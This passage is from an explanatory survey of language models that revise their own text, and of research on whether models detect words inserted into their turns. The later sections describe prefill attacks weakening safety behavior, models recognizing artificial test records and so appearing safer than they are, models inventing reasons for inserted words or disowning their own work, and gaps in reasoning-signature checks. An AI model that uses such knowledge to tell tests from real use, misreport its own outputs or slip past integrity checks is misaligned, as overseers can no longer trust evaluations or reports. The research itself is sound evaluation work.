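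Zhang and colleagues then compared Reflective Masking with ordinary fine-tuning of LLaDA, an open masked diffusion model. Reflective Masking raised accuracy from 30.6% to 39.4% on MBPP, a set of programming problems, but only from 22.4% to 24.8% on 500 mathematics problems, a difference of 12 problems, which could be due to chance. It also raised accuracy from 81.3% to 86.1% on a multiple-choice science test in which the model couldn't revise anything. Some of the benefit must therefore come from the training rather than from revision during generation.

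### Replacing visible words directly

*LLaDA2.1* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026) lets the model replace a visible word in a single pass, without blanking it first. The paper's two models, from Ant Group, have 16 billion parameters (mini) and 100 billion (flash). The software fills a blank when the probability of the model's most likely word is above one threshold, and replaces a visible word when a different word is most likely and its probability is above a second threshold. In the quality mode that Yao used, these thresholds are 0.7 and 0.5. If the text is "Hens give us milk" and the model gives "Cows" a probability of 0.6 at the first position, the software replaces "Hens" because 0.6 is above the second threshold. This saves a pass, but the wrong word is still visible when the model chooses its replacement and can influence the choice.

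Editing also allows faster drafting. A "speedy" mode lowers the threshold for filling blanks, so the models accept more doubtful words per pass and rely on later edits to correct them. The models write in blocks from left to right and revise freely within the current block. An optional setting lets them return to earlier blocks, which raised scores but slowed generation modestly.

### Inserting and deleting words

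Blanking and replacing words leave the number of positions unchanged, so a model that has written "Cows give milk" has no room to add "us". *Levenshtein Transformer* (Gu, Wang and Zhao, 2019) introduced an early model that can change the length of its text. The model, designed for tasks such as translation, repeatedly deletes words, inserts placeholders, and fills them in. In training, a program computes the shortest series of insertions and deletions that would produce the correct text, and the model learns to imitate those edits.

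In English-to-German translation, the model scored 27.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, and took 92 milliseconds per sentence. A left-to-right model scored 27.2 and took 369 milliseconds. But this version was trained on a left-to-right model's translations, and one trained on human translations scored 25.2. Insertion and deletion could undo each other indefinitely, so the software had to detect loops and limit the number of rounds. According to *Beyond In-Place Corruption* (2021), such models had mostly handled tasks with few correct answers, and researchers had no practical way to calculate the probability these models assigned to a text.

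In Edit Flows, the model estimates a rate for each possible insertion, deletion or substitution at every position. The software makes each edit with a probability equal to its rate times the length of a small time step. To create a training example, Havasi and colleagues align a starting text with a finished one to find the edits that separate them. Turning "Hens give milk" into "Cows give us milk", for example, takes one substitution and one insertion. They then apply a random selection of these edits and give the model the result. The loss combines a penalty on the rates of all edits with a reward for higher rates on the edits that are still missing.

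The default version starts from an empty text and only inserts. A second learned process runs backwards and deletes, so the software can take a long step forward and then a short step back. In the ideal case, this backward process deletes right and wrong words equally often, because the training examples leave out words at random. Any improvement must then come from the model rewriting the deleted parts, not from spotting errors.

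At 1.3 billion parameters and with equal training computation, a version that favors edits close together solved 14.0% of the problems on the programming test HumanEval and 14.8% on MBPP at the first attempt. A masked diffusion model solved 9.1% and 6.2%, and a left-to-right model solved 17.0% and 25.6%.

Ding and colleagues' model, DID, deletes words only to create training examples, and can only insert them during generation. They use "self-correction" to mean that inserting a word moves the later ones along. "Cows give milk" can become "Cows give us milk", but DID can't replace a word, so "Hens give us milk" can never become "Cows give us milk". DID's main advantage is speed, because it doesn't process blanks. It generated text up to 1.58 times as fast as a masked model when all texts had the same length, and up to 3.79 times as fast when lengths varied. Ding and colleagues have tested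 the method only on small models.

### Training on the wrong kind of error

A model that can edit its text may still fail to recognize its own errors. Bie and colleagues trained LLaDA2.1's editor by replacing correct words with random ones and having the model restore the originals. In use, the errors are words that the model itself chose because they seemed likely. Training might replace "capital" with "banana", but a real mistake is more often a plausible wrong number or name. The text mismatch therefore returns as a difference between the errors in training and those in use. Reviser, the model that writes with a cursor, had the same weakness. Bie and colleagues also used an augmentation technique to show LLaDA2.1 a wider variety of edits, so its training may have been somewhat more realistic than random replacement alone.

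Yao tried to close the gap by training on the model's own errors:

1. Software blanks 30 to 80% of a text.
2. The model fills in the blanks, without learning from this pass.
3. The software puts some of these guesses into the text and leaves other positions blank. It replaces 5% of the inserted guesses with random words.
4. In a second pass, the model learns to correct the wrong guesses, keep the right ones and fill in the remaining blanks.

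Yao added a small set of parameters to LLaDA2.1-mini and trained them on 50,000 English educational texts, leaving the generation procedure unchanged. The training loss gives filling blanks a weight of 1, correcting wrong words 0.3, and keeping right words 0.2. Each cell in the table gives the original model's result, then the retrained model's.

| Benchmark | Accuracy | Edits per 100 tokens | Passes per answer |
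|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (facts) | 43.7 / 44.6% | 4.5 / 2.6 | 66 / 64 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 82.4 / 84.0% | 2.7 / 1.8 | 62 / 57 |
| CMATH (Chinese school mathematics) | 82.3 / 87.8% | 4.3 / 1.7 | 101 / 255 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 30.0 / 30.0% | 2.3 / 1.5 | 1,548 / 1,566 |

The retrained model edited less on every test. Most of the gain on CMATH came from problems where the original model had copied its final answer wrongly. In one case, the original model correctly calculated that a bus would travel 1,440 kilometers but gave the answer as 4,440. On a TriviaQA question about a dog breed, the original model wrote 7,819 tokens of repeated revisions without reaching an answer, while the retrained one answered "labrador" after 49 tokens.

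These results don't prove that self-generated errors caused the improvement. Yao didn't train a comparison model on random errors using the same texts and amount of computation, and acknowledges that this test is needed. The retrained model also used two and a half times as many passes on CMATH, so the extra computation may have helped. The method didn't help on AIME, where both versions solved 9 of 30 problems. Yao suggests that better editing can fix a miscopied answer but can't supply reasoning that the model lacks.

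*Learn from Your Mistakes* (2026) describes training one model both to fill blanks and to correct errors, which requires a second pass during training. The resulting models did better than standard masked diffusion models with twice the training budget. This comparison partly controls for the extra computation, but it doesn't separate the effect of realistic errors from that of random ones either.

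The idea of training a model on its own errors dates back to at least 2019, when Gu and colleagues trained their model's deletion step partly on its own insertions. Reflective Masking comes close to this by training on wrong words chosen from a frozen model's most likely guesses. But a frozen model's errors can become outdated during training, as stored mistakes did in left-to-right models.

### Quality and cost compared with left-to-right models

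Bie and colleagues compared LLaDA2.1 with its predecessor, LLaDA2.0, which couldn't edit, and with left-to-right models on 33 benchmarks.

| Model | Average score | Tokens per pass |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA2.1-flash, quality mode | 73.5 | 3.64 |
| LLaDA2.1-flash, speedy mode | 72.3 | 5.93 |
| LLaDA2.0-flash | 72.4 | 3.08 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, left to right | 73.1 | 1 |
| Ling-flash-2.0, left to right | 71.5 | 1 |
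| LLaDA2.1-mini, quality mode | 63.9 | 3.12 |
| LLaDA2.1-mini, speedy mode | 62.1 | 5.34 |
| LLaDA2.0-mini | 63.4 | 2.60 |
| Qwen3-8B, left to right | 61.6 | 1 |
| Ling-mini-2.0, left to right | 64.7 | 1 |

The editing models are about as accurate as these left-to-right models and produce several tokens per pass. The comparison leaves out reasoning models, which can correct themselves in their traces. It also doesn't isolate the effect of editing, because LLaDA2.1 was also trained with reinforcement learning. Some scores fell, which the averages don't show. In speedy mode, the flash model scored 37.1 on the programming test BigCodeBench, compared with 41.6 for LLaDA2.0-flash. Speed also varies by task, from 13.8 tokens per pass on a version of HumanEval to 2.2 on a test of following instructions.

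A model can use fewer passes and still do more computation. In Yao's settings, each pass computes all 32 positions in a block. At 3.12 tokens per pass, the model processes about ten positions for every token it produces, while a left-to-right model processes one. It saves time by processing the positions in parallel, as in speculative decoding, so the savings should shrink on busy servers with little spare capacity.

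Attention in both directions also makes caching harder. Each token's keys and values depend on the whole text, including the blanks, so filling in a single word changes them at every position, as *Esoteric Language Models* (2025) explains. Even the prompt's cached states become stale, according to *Affix Cache for Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026). This happens after every pass unless the software recomputes everything, whereas in a left-to-right model it happens only after an edit. Many systems accept some staleness to save time. Fast-dLLM, for example, reuses the states of the surrounding text while the model works on one block and refreshes them before the next. *Fixed State, Long Reach* (2026) describes most such caches as only approximating full attention.

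LLaDA2.1 avoids much of this problem because each block attends only to itself and earlier blocks, so the cached states of finished blocks stay valid as the text grows. But if the model edits a finished block, the states of all later blocks become stale, as they do after an edit in a left-to-right model. The model can keep the cache exact by never revising finished blocks. Zhang and colleagues note that Reflective Masking, if applied directly to a model that writes in blocks, could revise only the current block.

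## Whether a model notices that its words were changed

Many experiments on edited text put altered words into a model's context and measured what it wrote next, but didn't test whether it could tell that the words weren't its own. If it can, it may respond to them differently, and a test that relies on inserted assistant text may measure the model's reaction to tampering instead of its ordinary behavior.

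### Two signs of a change

A model could detect an altered passage in two ways. The words may be unlike those it usually writes, or they may not fit the internal states it computed before that point, which largely determine what it would have written there. Suppose a user asks a model to think of a food, and its states at the end of the question make pizza a very likely answer. If someone starts the answer with "Haggis is", the style may match the model's own, but the topic conflicts with those states.

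Both signs survive when the software recomputes the whole context. Style depends only on the text. The states of the question depend only on the question and what comes before it, so recomputing them produces the same preference for pizza. Recomputation does remove any evidence in stale states. In the addition example, a model could in principle detect a conflict if stale states still carried the old 70 after someone corrected the subtotal. Deleting a reasoning trace and recomputing the rest also removes any plan the model formed in the trace.

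Some changes leave no sign, because a transformer keeps no separate record of which tokens it generated. If the model gave "pizza" and "pasta" equal probabilities and generated "pizza", someone could change the word to "pasta" and recompute the context without leaving any trace of the change.

### How familiar the text is

In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) tested whether a small chat model could recognize its own writing. They showed the model one text at a time and asked whether it had written that text. The table shows how often the model gave "Yes" a higher probability after its own text than after a person's. Guessing would give 50%.

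| Type of text | Chat model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights of news articles (CNN) | 57.2% | 50.0% |
| One-sentence news summaries (XSUM) | 61.0% | 50.3% |
| Answers based on Wikipedia articles (Dolly) | 52.3% | 49.5% |
| Continuations of varied documents (SAD) | 65.8% | 48.5% |

The chat model did better than chance on three of the four sets. The base model, which had no chat training, did not. In another version of the test, the model compared two texts side by side, and much of its success came from its own texts being longer. When the researchers trimmed all the texts to the same length, it could still tell its writing from a person's but had little or no ability to tell it from other chat models'. A model like this might therefore not notice if another chat model had rewritten its answer.

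Ackerman and Panickssery also isolated a direction in the model's internal vectors that was linked to correct judgments about authorship. Adding it made the model label almost any text as its own, and subtracting it made the model label text as not its own, whoever wrote it.

A model's own text is usually more predictable to it than other text, but Llama's judgments hardly followed predictability, and they would usually have been more accurate if based on it alone. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that predictability does affect what a model writes next. They measured the entropy of a model's predictions, H = −Σ p log p, which is low when the model is nearly certain of the next token. Five chat models read answers to the same 20 prompts, and each had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The gap was 0.1 to 0.4 nats in models with about 70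 billion parameters and close to zero in those with about 2 billion.

G. and Lindsey then added single tokens to a fixed context and measured how the entropy changed:

ΔH / H ≈ a · (S − H) / H + β

Here S is the surprise of the added token, −log p, and a and β are fitted numbers. A token drawn from the model's own probabilities has an average surprise equal to the entropy H. Suppose, using invented values, that H is 1 nat, a is 0.2 and β is 0. A token with a surprise of 3 nats then raises the entropy by 40%, to 1.4 nats. An unlikely inserted word can therefore make the model less certain of its next words, even if the model never mentions the insertion. In chats β was strongly negative, so the entropy fell even after tokens that were as surprising as expected.

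### Comparing an answer with an earlier intention

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey tested how a model's earlier internal states affect whether it notices that its words were changed. Claude models read a sentence and had to give the word that came to mind, but Lindsey filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as their answer. When asked in a follow-up message whether they had meant to say it, the models typically answered that it was an accident. Anthropic first published the paper in October 2025 and summarized it in *Signs of introspection in large language models*.

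Lindsey then repeated the conversation while adding a vector for "bread" to the model's internal states as it processed the sentence, before the inserted word. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, Claude Opus 4.1 became significantly less likely to disown the word, but only when the vector was added to layers just past the middle of the model. In some cases it invented a reason for having thought of bread. Adding the vector only at the follow-up question did not have a similar effect. The model's judgment must therefore depend partly on states from before the word appeared.

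G. and Lindsey found the same dependence in Llama-3.1-70B without adding any artificial vector. The model answered a request such as "Think of a food" and then reported whether someone had inserted the start of its answer. When the start had been inserted, the model gave the correct report a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 across five topics. The researchers then replaced the cached keys and values of the user's request with those from a request that matched the inserted text, such as "Describe haggis". The probability fell below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth. When the model had chosen its own topic, the reverse swap made it falsely report an insertion for all eight topics tested, although not at every point where the researchers tried the swap.

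The swap worked even when made after the answer was complete, just before the report. The model therefore seems to make this comparison only when it needs to report on it. The part of the swap related to surprise had no effect by itself, and the rest produced the full effect. Reporting an insertion and becoming less certain after one appear to be separate processes.

Much of the criticism of Lindsey's work concerns another test in the same paper. Lindsey told the models that a researcher might inject a "thought", added a concept vector, and asked whether they detected one. At the best settings, Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, with no false reports in 100 trials without a vector. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated this test with 821 concepts on two large open models. Qwen3-235B reported an injection in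 up to 53.9% of its coherent responses, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 13.9%. About three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but don't reliably identify what it is.

Some of the positive answers may not have come from detection. When the researchers injected a vector at certain layers and asked whether *another* model had received a thought, Qwen answered yes just as often. Even at a setting where the effect seemed genuine, it claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands. These results are a reason to distrust a model's explanation of why it said something, but they don't overturn the experiment with inserted words, where the added concept had to match the word.

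Lederman and Mahowald also replaced "Ok" in the model's own turn with the concept word, without adding a vector. Neither model ever reported an injected thought, so the out-of-place word alone wasn't enough to trigger a false report.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, came closer to a pure state mismatch, in which the model's cached states change but the text does not. They added a concept vector only while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B computed the cache for a fixed first exchange, removed it, and then asked the model whether there had been an injection. The vector raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included a document on how a model might access its earlier states, the vector raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. The same document lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B from 75.2% to 37.9%, so a prompt that helps one model can hurt another.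 None of these experiments used the stale states that an ordinary edit leaves behind, which may be harder to detect than a strong artificial vector.

### A test based on stable preferences

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study from June 2026, measured what models do when someone inserts text into their turns. Prefill awareness is their term for a model's ability to tell its own output from text that someone else has supplied or changed. They deliberately chose harmless topics, because a model that rejects a harmful passage may simply be refusing, without recognizing that the passage isn't its own. The test had four steps:

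1. GPT-5 wrote questions with two options, such as "Tea or coffee?". After removing duplicates, the researchers had 1,527.
2. GPT-5 rephrased each question in seven ways. For each model, the researchers kept only the questions on which it chose the same option all seven times. This left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5.
3. They inserted text in favor of the option the model didn't prefer. For comparison, they also inserted text in favor of the one it did.
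4. The model continued, and GPT-5 judged which option it finally chose. The researchers then asked the model whether any of its earlier text had come from someone else, and it had to answer without reasoning first.

They inserted the text in three places. The table shows how often Opus 4.5's report did not match its behavior when the text favored the wrong option.

| Inserted text | Reported the insertion but followed it | Returned to its own preference without reporting it |
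|---|---|---|
| Unfinished reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| About the first 25 words of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| A complete earlier reply, before a request for a final answer | 4% | 28% |

Opus 4.5 reported between 9% (in earlier replies) and 35% (in reasoning) of these insertions, and it never reported its own text as inserted. The "reasoning" was visible text marked as thinking, because the researchers couldn't insert text into Claude's private trace. Two smaller Claude models and Gemini 3 Flash also did better than chance, while the other four models almost never reported an insertion.

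These rates depend heavily on the question. With the most effective question Wang and colleagues tried, Opus 4.5 reported 95% of the insertions into its reasoning. Warning models that someone might insert text also increased detection, but led to more false reports.

When another model rephrased the inserted text without changing which option it supported, the odds that Opus 4.5 reported the insertion rose by a factor of 4.7. For example, a reporting rate of 10% would rise to about 34%. Rephrasing had almost no effect on whether Opus 4.5 returned to its own preference. The odds that its final choice contradicted the inserted text were 32 times as high when the text supported an option it did not prefer rather than its preferred one. Whether Gemini 3 Flash reported an insertion depended on which option the text supported, not on the text's style.

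### Changing course without reporting anything

A model can return to its usual answer without judging who wrote the inserted text, because the question is still in the context and still makes that answer more likely. Suppose the question alone makes "indie games" 50 times as likely as "blockbuster games" to be the final answer, and an inserted passage shifts the odds towards blockbusters by a factor of 10. The odds are still 5 to 1 for indie games, so the model returns to them 83% of the time. To report the insertion, the model must also judge who wrote the text, which it may never do unless someone asks.

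This may be why, across models and types of insertion, Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.08) between how accurately models detected insertions and how often they returned to their usual preference.

### What tests with inserted text measure

Text inserted as if a model had written it can weaken the model's safety behavior, so developers have reason to test how their models respond to it. Some safety tests give a model a record in which it appears to have begun a harmful action, and check whether it continues. A model that stops may be rejecting the action, or it may have recognized that the record is artificial, in which case the test could make it look safer than it is. Wang and colleagues found that Opus 4.5, when asked, identified the earlier turns in such records as not its own 88% of the time.

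The 88% figure has no proper control because it is hard to get Opus 4.5 to produce comparable harmful records itself. A model may also disown text for reasons unrelated to authorship. On records of programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 disowned almost everything, including most of its own successful work. GPT-5.2 and Gemini models were more likely to say they had written successful work than failed work. In another case, the testing software had added hidden formatting tags to GPT-5.2's messages. Opus 4.5 mentioned these tags as evidence, and removing them substantially changed how often models disowned the messages.

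For a fairer comparison, Wang and colleagues replaced single replies in existing conversations and gave 14 models the same 2,772 test items. The best model, Opus 4.6, scored 0.80, meaning it would rate a replaced reply as more suspicious than an original one about 80% of the time. But when the researchers simply asked the models to continue, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 mentioned a replacement, and they rarely did.

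A test isn't valid just because the model doesn't report the inserted text, since the insertion can still affect its predictions. This also applies to the tests of recovery from planted errors, especially those that used another model's writing. Text in the tested model's own style removes one cue, but it may still conflict with what the model would have written. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting detection and changes in behavior separately, and checking for detection in any evaluation that depends on inserted text.

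### Signed and encrypted reasoning

A service can also check for alterations itself. According to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, each block of Claude's reasoning comes with a cryptographic signature, which the service checks when a developer sends the block back to verify that Claude generated it. AWS's *Thinking encryption* says that the signature field also holds the full reasoning in encrypted form, so the developer can store and return it but can't read it. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, a post on a cryptography blog, finds that similar blocks from two providers appear to be authenticated, which would make any change to them detectable.

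Proving that a block is genuine doesn't show that the rest of the conversation is unchanged, because a developer could return the block after editing the question that led to it. Anthropic has since added a validity check that also requires the block to come back with the same system prompt, tools and messages that produced it. Anthropic gives as its reason that people make such edits to train other models on Claude's output without permission.

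By this description, the check has gaps. It covers what came before a reasoning block, so it wouldn't detect a change to the visible answer after it unless a later block depended on that answer. A conversation without reasoning blocks has nothing to check. If the service drops a mismatched block instead of rejecting the request, the altered messages stay in the context. A valid signature also doesn't mean that the reasoning is correct, so a block in which Claude itself wrote "42 + 38 = 70" would pass.
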